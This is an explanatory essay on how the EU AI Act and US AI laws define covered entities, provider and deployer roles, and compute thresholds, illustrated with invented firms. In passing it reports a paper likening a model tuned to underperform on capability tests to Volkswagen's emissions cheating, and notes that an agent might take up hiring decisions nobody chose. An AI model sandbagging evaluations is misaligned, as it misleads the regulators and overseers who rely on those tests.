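# How organizational form and legal definitions decide who is covered by AI rules

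## How an AI rule decides whom it covers

Each law on artificial intelligence (AI) must define which people and organizations have duties under it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most of its duties on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It puts lighter duties on the deployer, which is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Several American states have passed AI laws with other definitions. A law's duties apply only to the people and organizations that meet its definitions, called covered entities, even if others do much the same work.

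An organization can stop being covered by an AI rule by changing its structure, its role, its location or the way it releases a model, even while the activity continues. Some legislatures intended this result and others overlooked it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a rule defines whom it covers.

### Legal persons and corporate groups

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness* (Pargendler, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of separation between a company and its owners. "Asset partitioning" keeps their property apart, so that the creditors of one cannot simply take from the other. "Regulatory partitioning" keeps the company's other legal duties and characteristics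 apart from those of its owners. For instance, if a minority shareholder has signed a non-compete agreement, the agreement does not stop the company from competing.

A large business usually consists of a parent company and the subsidiaries it owns, each of which is a separate legal person. When a statute places a duty on "the provider" and the provider is one subsidiary, that subsidiary owes the duty. The parent and the other subsidiaries owe it only if the statute's wording or a court's interpretation includes them.

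The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this separation in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). Congress had offered money for HIV/AIDS work abroad only to organizations with an explicit policy against prostitution and sex trafficking. In 2013 the Court held that imposing this condition on American organizations violated their freedom of speech. The same organizations then sought the same protection for their foreign affiliates. The majority refused because the affiliates were separately incorporated abroad, and foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The condition therefore still bound the foreign affiliates, but not the American organizations in the same charitable network.

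The legal separation between a company and its owners is weaker than that case may suggest. Pargendler argues that courts and legislatures routinely look through a company to whoever controls it, even when there is no fraud. American sanctions cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned persons. A British court refused to treat a film as British when an American company owned and controlled ninety percent of the British company that made it. In her account, how far a duty extends within a corporate group is a policy choice for each area of law. A drafter can write a duty to cover the whole group. If the drafter leaves the point open, a court may have to decide it based on the statute's purpose.

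### The tests a rule can combine

The AI Act most often decides whom it covers by role, such as provider or deployer. The same company can be the provider of one product and the deployer of another.

AI rules may measure a company's size by its staff, revenue or spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample statutory wording that would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In the European Union's AI Act, size often affects how demanding a company's duties are, but not whether the Act covers it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives "small mid-cap" companies some relief that only smaller firms had before. The benefits include simpler technical documentation and capped fines, according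 to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

An AI rule may cover an organization because of its legal status, meaning what kind of body it is. The AI Act's definition of a deployer expressly includes public authorities and agencies. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, as applying to corporations that used AI, unless the federal Small Business Administration classed them as small. A government office running the same software as a corporation would be a deployer under the AI Act but would fall outside a rule for corporations.

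Coverage depends partly on whether the organization or its product has a link to the place where the law applies. The AI Act covers a provider outside the EU if the provider places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there, or if people in the EU use the system's output. It covers a deployer that is established in the EU.

The last test concerns what the rule regulates, which can be a model, a system built on models, or a use. The AI Act, for example, treats education as a high-risk area of use. To define which models are covered, legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) compares several such definitions. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations,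 which alone determined whether a general-purpose model was covered. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk", but the European Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the category because of its capabilities.

How a statute joins its tests matters as much as where it sets them, as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, illustrates. The version that the state senate passed in May covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. Bullock and colleagues point out that the first version guarded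 against missing capable models that needed little compute, and the second against catching models that had become cheap. A developer must fail every test to escape a rule that joins them with "or", but only one to escape a rule that joins them with "and", so each condition added with "and" is another fact that a developer might change to avoid the rule.

Lawyers and economists also sort rules into entity-based and activity-based ones, but not all of them define the terms the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan classify a rule by what triggers it, so a rule is entity-based if it applies because of some feature of the organization, such as its annual spending. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), by the Bank for International Settlements economists Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, classifies a rule by what it constrains. By that test, a bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based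 because it limits the combination of the bank's activities, while an operating standard for payments is activity-based because it concerns only payments.

The two usages can classify the same rule differently. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house constrains a single activity, but Borio and colleagues note that in practice it may apply only to certain kinds of firm, notably banks, which leaves room for arbitrage. Coverage depends on what triggers a rule. In that sense, an entity-based rule applies because of what an organization is, and an activity-based rule applies because of what someone does, regardless of who they are.

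Tessel, an invented company in Toronto, has developed a machine-learning system that ranks applicants for university places, and sells it under its own name to universities in Canada and Spain. It is the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market, and must meet the duties of such a provider once they apply. The table shows how much can change when just one of these facts is different.

| Changed fact | Test | Position under the AI Act |
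|---|---|---|
| Tessel stops selling in Spain, and nobody in the EU uses the rankings | Territory | Outside the Act |
| Tessel swaps the learned model for a points formula that its staff wrote | Object (system) | Outside the Act, which excludes systems resting solely on human-written rules |
| Tessel adapts the software to allot lecture rooms and sells it only for that | Object (use) | Inside the Act, outside the high-risk duties |
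| Tessel builds the system for a Madrid firm, which markets it under the Madrid firm's name | Role | The Madrid firm is the provider |
| Tessel transfers the product and all its contracts to a new subsidiary, which markets it under its own name | Legal person | The subsidiary is the provider |

In the last two rows, the same system still ranks the same applicants, but a different company owes the provider's duties. The change may also affect whether the company responsible has the money and technical knowledge to carry them out.

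Tessel's size would not exempt it from the Act, but under the $1 billion spending test it would never have been covered. A developer spending $1.2 billion a year could avoid coverage under that test by splitting its spending evenly between two companies, unless the law added their spending together. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this manoeuvre and predict that existing legal doctrines would defeat it, because so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

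### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Tessel's exit from Spain is lawful avoidance. The Act exists to protect people in the EU from harmful systems, and after the exit no one there is exposed to Tessel's system. If Tessel had kept selling in Spain and hidden the sales, that would have been evasion, because the Act's duties would still have applied and the company would have broken them.

Now suppose Tessel runs the system in Toronto, where an employee glances at each ranking and then sends the Spanish university a recommendation in her own name. Tessel could argue that the university is using a human judgment, not the output of an AI system, though the applicants face much the same risk as before. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe an arrangement of this kind and class it as "avoision", conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. They count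 conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent in some way, and makes economic sense, for example because it costs less than compliance.

The first of these criteria is the hardest to apply. The Act's preamble states that the law should cover foreign providers that intend their output for use in the EU, partly to prevent circumvention, so a court might well reject Tessel's argument, in which case the arrangement was a breach from the start. Pargendler recounts a similar American case from 1905, in which the defendants had set up a corporation to hide the illegal freight rebates they received. They pleaded that the corporation was a separate person, and the court found the plea "neither new, nor deserving of new success". No court had interpreted the AI Act when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they accept that rulings may make some of their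 strategies implausible.

They sort the strategies into three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies if the strategy works.

- **Scope.** The organization arranges matters so that the Act does not apply at all, for instance by arguing that its product is not an AI system or has no sufficient link to the EU market. Tessel's employee in Toronto belongs here.
- **Exemptions.** The organization fits its work into a carve-out, chiefly those for scientific research and for open-source release, and escapes all or some of the duties.
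- **Categories.** The organization accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter class: deployer instead of provider, or a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk line.

For each tier, the paper offers precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which produced similar crops that were not technically "genetically modified". Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific-research exemption from international whaling rules. The paper also likens a model tuned to underperform on capability tests to the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. That comparison doesn't fit, because Volkswagen's conduct was illegal and is therefore a precedent for evasion.

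Yew and colleagues rely on precedent because the Act was so new that there was so far "little documentation of avoision in the wild". Their tiers are predictions based on the wording of the Act and on what firms did under other laws. They can help an enforcer see where firms might get around a definition, but they are not evidence of how often firms have tried.

### Costs, fines and other motives

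The argument for expecting avoision rests on the cost of compliance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and could add up to 17% to development costs. For the first figure they cite a 2024 paper by Florence Koh, Kathrin Grosse and Giovanni Apruzzese on practitioners' views of the Act and, apparently by mistake, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which predates the Act by years. The second comes from a 2021 note by Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, published three years before the Act took its final form. Laurer and colleagues wrote the note to correct people who had applied the percentage to all AI spending, and they treated 17% as a maximum for high-risk systems whose makers had no comparable procedures in place. Both figures are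 best taken as upper bounds for a firm that has no such procedures yet.

The paper compares these costs with the Act's largest fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but that fine applies only to practices the Act bans outright. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's or deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. If Tessel spends €2 million on developing its system and turns over €20 million a year, compliance at the 17% ceiling costs €340,000 and the largest fine is €600,000. A firm of that size has a real financial reason to look for a lawful way to avoid the Act's duties. For a developer with billions in revenue, a few hundred thousand euros per system is negligible but the possible fine is substantial, so if such a company restructures to escape the Act, it is more likely trying to avoid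 disclosure or delay than the cost of compliance.

A company may also have restructured for reasons unrelated to AI rules. The usual reason is asset partitioning, which means using a separate subsidiary to keep the debts of a risky venture away from the rest of the group. Sometimes regulators want the separation. Borio and colleagues suggest that large technology companies may need to put their financial business into designated subsidiaries so that supervisors can regulate it properly. A new company on an organization chart is therefore weak evidence of avoision unless there is other evidence, such as its timing or an internal document.

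Some rules exclude organizations on purpose. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says one advantage of compute thresholds is that they automatically exempt smaller developers, which helps competition. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high spending threshold for a similar reason, and also because regulators have limited time and expertise. The AI Act exempts scientific research to support innovation, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that a firm using the research or open-source exemption may be doing exactly what the Act intends. The difficult cases are organizations that meet the terms of an exclusion the legislature wrote for someone else.

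## Provider or deployer: how roles shift under the EU AI Act

A company can reduce its duties under the EU AI Act without qualifying for an exclusion. Providers have far more duties than deployers, so a company that sells an AI system has a reason to pass the provider role to its customers, and a customer that adapts a system has a reason to refuse that role. Article 25 sets out when the role moves from one to the other.

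### What each role owes

Article 3(3) defines the provider and applies whether or not anyone pays for the system. Article 3(4) defines the deployer as whoever has authority over the system's use, so when a recruiter runs a screening tool at work, her employer is the deployer.

One organization can be both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds a hiring tool and uses it under its own name holds both roles. A bank that buys a finished tool starts out as only a deployer.

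The difference between providers and deployers matters most for high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as machinery. The rest are intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The table compares the main duties for Annex III systems.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
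| Before use | Manages risks, writes technical documentation, completes a conformity assessment, registers the system in an EU database | Public bodies and some private deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Data | Answers for the data used to train and test the system | Answers for the data it feeds in, as far as it controls them |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained people to do so |
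| Records | Keeps the documentation for ten years | Keeps the system's logs for at least six months |
| During use | Monitors performance, corrects faults, reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, watches for risks, reports them to the provider and the authorities |
| People affected | Writes instructions for deployers | Tells workers, and people about whom the system helps to decide |

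A conformity assessment is a check before release that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring and most other Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. To do so, the provider must know what data trained the system and how the developers tested it, which a company that only bought the system rarely knows. A customer that unexpectedly becomes the provider may therefore have duties it cannot perform alone.

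### Three ways to become the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, consolidated to include the July 2026 amendments, lists three events that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system.

A company can become a provider by rebranding another company's system. Tessel, the invented Toronto company, already sells its applicant-ranking system in Spain. If a Madrid firm puts its own logo on that system and resells it, the Madrid firm becomes the provider, even if it has not changed the code.

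Another is a substantial modification of a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after release, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), traces the concept to EU product safety law. As a rule of thumb, that law treats a change as substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures.

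A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, though product safety guidance allows the assessor to reuse tests on parts the change did not affect. Under the Act, when a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if they stay within limits the provider set in advance and documented.

The remaining trigger is a change to a system's intended purpose that causes it to become high-risk. If a university in Valencia buys Tessel's software for allotting lecture rooms and starts using it to rank applicants, the university becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This trigger expressly includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and it requires no technical change.

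### What the first provider still owes

After any of these events, the company that first released the system is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". It remains the provider of every copy that nobody has rebranded, modified or repurposed. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, warning of known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, for instance to run tests. The first provider may still protect its trade secrets and intellectual property.

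The original provider can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. As worded, the opt-out covers only changes of purpose. It does not cover a system that a reseller rebrands or a customer substantially modifies, because that system was already high-risk.

Article 25(4) separately requires a company that supplies a system, model or component for someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. CERRE points out that suppliers can't opt out of this paragraph. If a customer builds a chatbot into a hiring tool, a chatbot vendor that has forbidden high-risk uses might therefore owe nothing under Article 25(2) but still have to provide much the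 same help under Article 25(4). The Act doesn't specify which paragraph prevails.

It also does not directly require the customer to tell the vendor about a modification. A vendor that serves thousands of customers through an API may never learn that one of them has taken over its role as provider.

### Stating a narrow purpose

Whether an Annex III system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states. Article 3(12) defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A vendor could therefore sell a tool that is very good at ranking people, call it a "document assistant", forbid its use in hiring in the terms of service, and treat itself as the provider of a system that is not high-risk.

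Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor could not avoid high-risk classification just by stating that high-risk uses are excluded if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. If a vendor presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it, the system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Selling a hiring system in pieces that each look harmless would not avoid classification either, because the Commission would assess linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Adding a human reviewer, which matters more under some American state laws, also would not change the system's purpose.

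A vendor that clearly limits its product's intended use in all its materials, and sells it accordingly, has a stronger case that it need not meet the requirements for other uses. The Act allows such limits with good reason, since a company that really makes timetabling software should not have to certify it for admissions.

The vendor's description of its system can therefore determine whether a customer is a provider or a deployer. Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. If the vendor marketed the assistant for every purpose, the draft guidelines treat it as high-risk from the start. The vendor is then the provider and the employer only a deployer, because the change-of-purpose trigger covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the vendor consistently excluded hiring, the employer has changed the purpose and becomes the provider. The same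 exclusion releases the vendor from its duty to cooperate under Article 25(2), so the employer takes on a provider's duties with less help from the vendor.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a tool like Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines the specific use, so the user, not the provider, defines the intended purpose and may take on a provider's obligations. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. The user's choice makes the user a provider only through Article 25, and only if the vendor had kept the system out of the high-risk class. However, the Commission's draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

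### Settings, prompts and contracts

A deployer that never retrains a model may still become a provider. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks the ways of customizing a general-purpose model by depth. The lightest is writing prompts, followed by adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, letting the model draw on the company's own documents, and combining such documents with elaborate prompts in a custom chatbot. Further training goes deeper, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, goes deepest. The depth of the change matters a good deal in deciding who is the provider of a *model*, which has its own rules.

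For a high-risk *system*, the depth of a modification matters much less. A deployer that uses one prompt to turn a general assistant into an applicant-ranking tool has changed its purpose as surely as one that retrained it. Limiting changes to settings and prompts helps only if the system was high-risk from the start, its purpose remains the one the vendor assessed, and either the vendor foresaw the change or it doesn't affect compliance. The Act allows such changes, and an employer that follows the vendor's instructions is acting as a deployer should.

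Contracts can only partly control who holds a provider's obligations. The rebranding trigger applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, so the Madrid firm could agree with Tessel that Tessel will keep them. The triggers for substantial modification and change of purpose have no such exception. A retailer that substantially modifies a hiring system becomes its provider even if the sales contract names the vendor as provider, though the contract may still determine which of them pays for the compliance work.

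The rules are not entirely clear even for rebranding. Article 25(2) ends the first provider's status after *any* of the three events, apparently including a rebranding whose contract left the duties with that provider. Article 25 also does not specify whether an authority must respect the contract or may pursue the company whose name is on the product, so a reseller that relies on its contract alone takes a risk.

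### CERRE's hiring cases

In a paper for CERRE, Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, tests these rules on hypothetical cases, mostly about hiring. In the main one, a retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it only for ranking candidates against a set profile for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department then reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who would fit the post.

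If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the provider. Promotion is a different listed use from recruitment, and CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be presumed substantial. The new data and the video feature could each also affect compliance. The vendor is then no longer the provider of the retailer's version, but it must help the retailer comply.

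Schnurr then softens the facts in four ways.

In the variant that seems mildest, the retailer adds no data or functions but uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs. The listed use is still recruitment, and CERRE regards an expansion within one listed use as ambiguous. A literal reading of Article 3(23) suggests that the retailer becomes a new provider, because the vendor assessed the system for shop assistants and the retailer now uses it to rank accountants. But this reading might make an employer a provider each time it advertised a new kind of job. The Act contains no threshold for when such an expansion turns a deployer into a provider.

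The retailer might instead retrain the system regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. The retailer can remain a deployer if the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on such changes, and the changes stay within those limits. Without such planning, a change large enough to affect compliance could make the retailer the provider, perhaps without the retailer noticing.

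In another variant, the retailer's HR staff use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The retailer has a good argument that it is still a deployer, since the vendor built those controls and presumably expected customers to use them. The argument is weaker if the vendor tested only a narrow range of settings and the retailer goes beyond it. CERRE leaves the case open because the risk to applicants may change even though the code and training data have not.

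In the last variant, the vendor, rather than the retailer, changes the system by replacing its underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. This significantly affects the accuracy of the system's predictions. Because the vendor made the change, it remains the provider on any interpretation, and the retailer remains a deployer. It is unclear whether the vendor has to carry out a new conformity assessment.

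Much in these variants depends on an assessment written by the vendor, not the retailer. A vendor can assess its system for a wide range of jobs, data and settings, which costs it more, or assess it narrowly and leave customers to become providers whenever they use the system beyond that scope. CERRE calls this a strategic choice about how to distribute the burden. Because a narrow assessment looks like caution, it is also one of the least visible ways for a vendor to shed the provider's role.

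A customer could also exploit the threshold by making many small changes, each too minor to count as a substantial modification. As a possible safeguard, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of updates has added up to one, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden.

Risk can grow even when nobody has crossed a threshold. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and other vendors' systems use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm levels. A planned update to the first system may count as routine but still push the others outside the range in which their makers validated them. The same could happen to an employer that chains several hiring tools together.

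### Tools built on a chatbot, and the office assistant

In another case, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system that its vendor has not marketed as high-risk. Using the vendor's API, the company builds a tool that takes a job description and a batch of CVs, applies a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company is now the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose. It arguably also meets the ordinary definition of a provider in Article 3(3), since it developed a tool and put it into service for its own use. This case fits Hacker and Holweg's description of the regulatory boundaries for high-risk applications as "comparatively straightforward".

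The roles are much less clear when the company gives the same system to all its employees as an office assistant. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they may ask the assistant to summarize CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Nobody in management has decided to use AI for hiring. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. It has the same doubt about a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, and then grade the students' work by hand.

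CERRE objects that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. That could defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk, because customers use general-purpose systems for almost everything. The objection is persuasive for a company whose HR officer once asked such a system to summarize a long CV, since a conformity assessment would be expensive and do very little to protect applicants.

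CERRE's paper is part of a series that received support or input from several of its corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper states that the views are the author's own and that the members are not responsible for them. Microsoft sells an office assistant like the one in this example, and would benefit if its customers could use it without fear of becoming providers. That is a reason to test the argument against its alternative, which CERRE discusses less.

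Applicants lose protections if the vendor has consistently excluded hiring from the assistant's purposes and the employer's use falls below the threshold. Legally, there is then no high-risk system, so nobody has a provider's duties for one, and the employer doesn't have a deployer's duties, such as telling applicants about the system. Nobody has assessed the assistant for hiring, yet a recruiter who reads only its comparisons may reject people because of them.

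Under the Commission's draft, a system meant for a listed use can avoid the high-risk class if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people by automatically evaluating personal aspects of them. Summarizing a transcript might count as preparatory, while comparing candidates on their skills comes close to profiling. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final choice. A threshold based on influence over the decision would exclude most casual users but include a recruiter who relies on the comparisons. Employers would still have to find out how their staff use the assistant.

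The change-of-purpose trigger may fail for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The trigger requires somebody to have modified the system's purpose. But an agent with access to a company's systems might start sorting job applicants as one step in a broader task, although neither the vendor nor the employer chose that use. CERRE concludes that the trigger is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

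### Microsoft, schools and the GDPR

The cases so far are hypothetical, but data protection law has a documented dispute about shifting responsibility. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, has fewer duties. Under Microsoft's terms for supplying its 365 Education software to schools, the schools were the controllers and Microsoft was largely a processor.

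In 2024 the Vienna privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about Microsoft's education software. It argued that schools could neither negotiate Microsoft's terms nor see what the software did with pupils' data, so nobody gave pupils a full answer when they asked for their data. In October 2025 the authority found that Microsoft had itself violated the pupil's right of access.

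A chatbot vendor that leaves its customers to become providers is in much the same position as Microsoft with schools. In both cases, the larger company knows how the product works, writes the terms, and leaves the legal role to a customer that lacks the information to perform it. But under the GDPR, a contract cannot make a school the controller of processing whose purposes and means Microsoft determines, and a processor that starts to determine them becomes a controller by law. The AI Act has no general test of control and relies instead on names, stated purposes and modifications. These are easier to verify than control, but companies can also arrange them more easily.

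The GDPR also allows two organizations to be joint controllers, whereas Article 25 of the AI Act replaces one provider with another and leaves the first with at most a duty to cooperate. In the office assistant example, the vendor controls the model and the employer controls its use, so shared responsibility would fit the facts better than making either company solely responsible. The employer remains a controller of its applicants' personal data whatever its role under the AI Act.

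### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed both dates. It received the Council's final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The duties were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers are meant to follow. The first of those standards appeared only in October 2026.

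No record can therefore exist yet of companies giving up the provider's role to escape these duties, and a vendor that narrows its stated purpose today may simply be preparing to comply. The delay also gives vendors time to settle their wording and contracts. Article 111(2) creates a further incentive, because a system released before a cut-off date, originally 2 August 2026, is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

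The guidance that could resolve the unclear hiring cases is also late. On 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft mentions Article 25 only in passing, but a footnote promises separate guidelines on it. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidelines on substantial modification. Neither set appears to have been published by 24 November 2026. The new guidance that Uuk (2026) reported that day in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* was a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must make.

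## Splitting the training of a model between organizations

Article 25 transfers the provider's role only for high-risk systems. The general-purpose models built into such systems have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025 and have carried fines since August 2026. These rules also place duties on the provider, but the Act does not specify when a company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) made this depend on how much computing power the company used. California and New York also use computing power to decide which developers of advanced models their laws cover. All three sets of rules therefore raise the question of whose computing power counts when several organizations train a model together.

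### Counting training compute

To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For many large language models, the developer can estimate the training compute from two figures:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. By this formula, training a model with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.7×10^23 FLOP. The developer can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%.

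*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the usual reasons for using compute in law: it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The European Commission adds that a single compute figure reflects both model size and the amount of data, but it also calls compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions.

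Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech can exceed this threshold and still be too narrow to qualify. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk, and its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

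The 10^25 count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider threw away. The provider may leave out safety testing and failed experiments. If it starts from an existing model's weights (the parameters that training has already set), it must also add the compute that produced them, even if another company did that training.

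### The one-third test

The guidelines treat a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a large model on the same extra data takes more compute than training a small one.

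If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

If the original model had no systemic risk, a modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes, publish a summary of the data it added, adopt a copyright policy for that data and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

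Few companies are likely to reach the threshold, as the European Commission intended. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high and explains that it lets most developers build on existing models without becoming providers. For example, the rule does not cover a firm that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records.

The objection to the compute threshold is that a dangerous change can take little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a downstream developer can raise risk by improving a model's capabilities or compromising its safety features, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. The Commission reasons that a modification using a third of the original compute will probably change the risk significantly, but this doesn't show that a smaller one won't. The guidelines partly allow for smaller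 modifications, since they treat the one-third figure as only an indicator of a significant change. The FAQ is narrower, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically" when they exceed one third. A firm that stripped out a model's safeguards with little compute would cite the FAQ, and the Commission would have to rely on the broader wording of its guidelines.

### Three firms in a row

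Suppose a company releases a model that took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for a modifier is 10^25 FLOP. Three hypothetical firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, then train the model further in turn, each adding 0.9×10^25 FLOP and passing the result on. The table gives all amounts in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Firm | Model as received | Firm adds | Total added so far | A third of the model as received |
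|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Birch | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Cedar | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

If the Commission judges each step alone, none of the firms becomes a provider. The only provider is the company that did the first 3×10^25 FLOP of training, even though the final model has taken 5.7×10^25, nearly twice as much. This holds whether "the original model" means the first company's release or the version each firm received, although the second reading raises the threshold at every step. Under the second reading, eight successive modifications, each adding just under a third to the model's training compute, could increase it almost tenfold without producing a new provider.

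If the Commission adds the steps together, Birch exceeds the threshold because the total reaches 1.8×10^25. The result for Cedar then depends on whether Birch's version is a new model. If it is, Cedar's count restarts at zero and stays below a third; otherwise, Cedar also exceeds the threshold.

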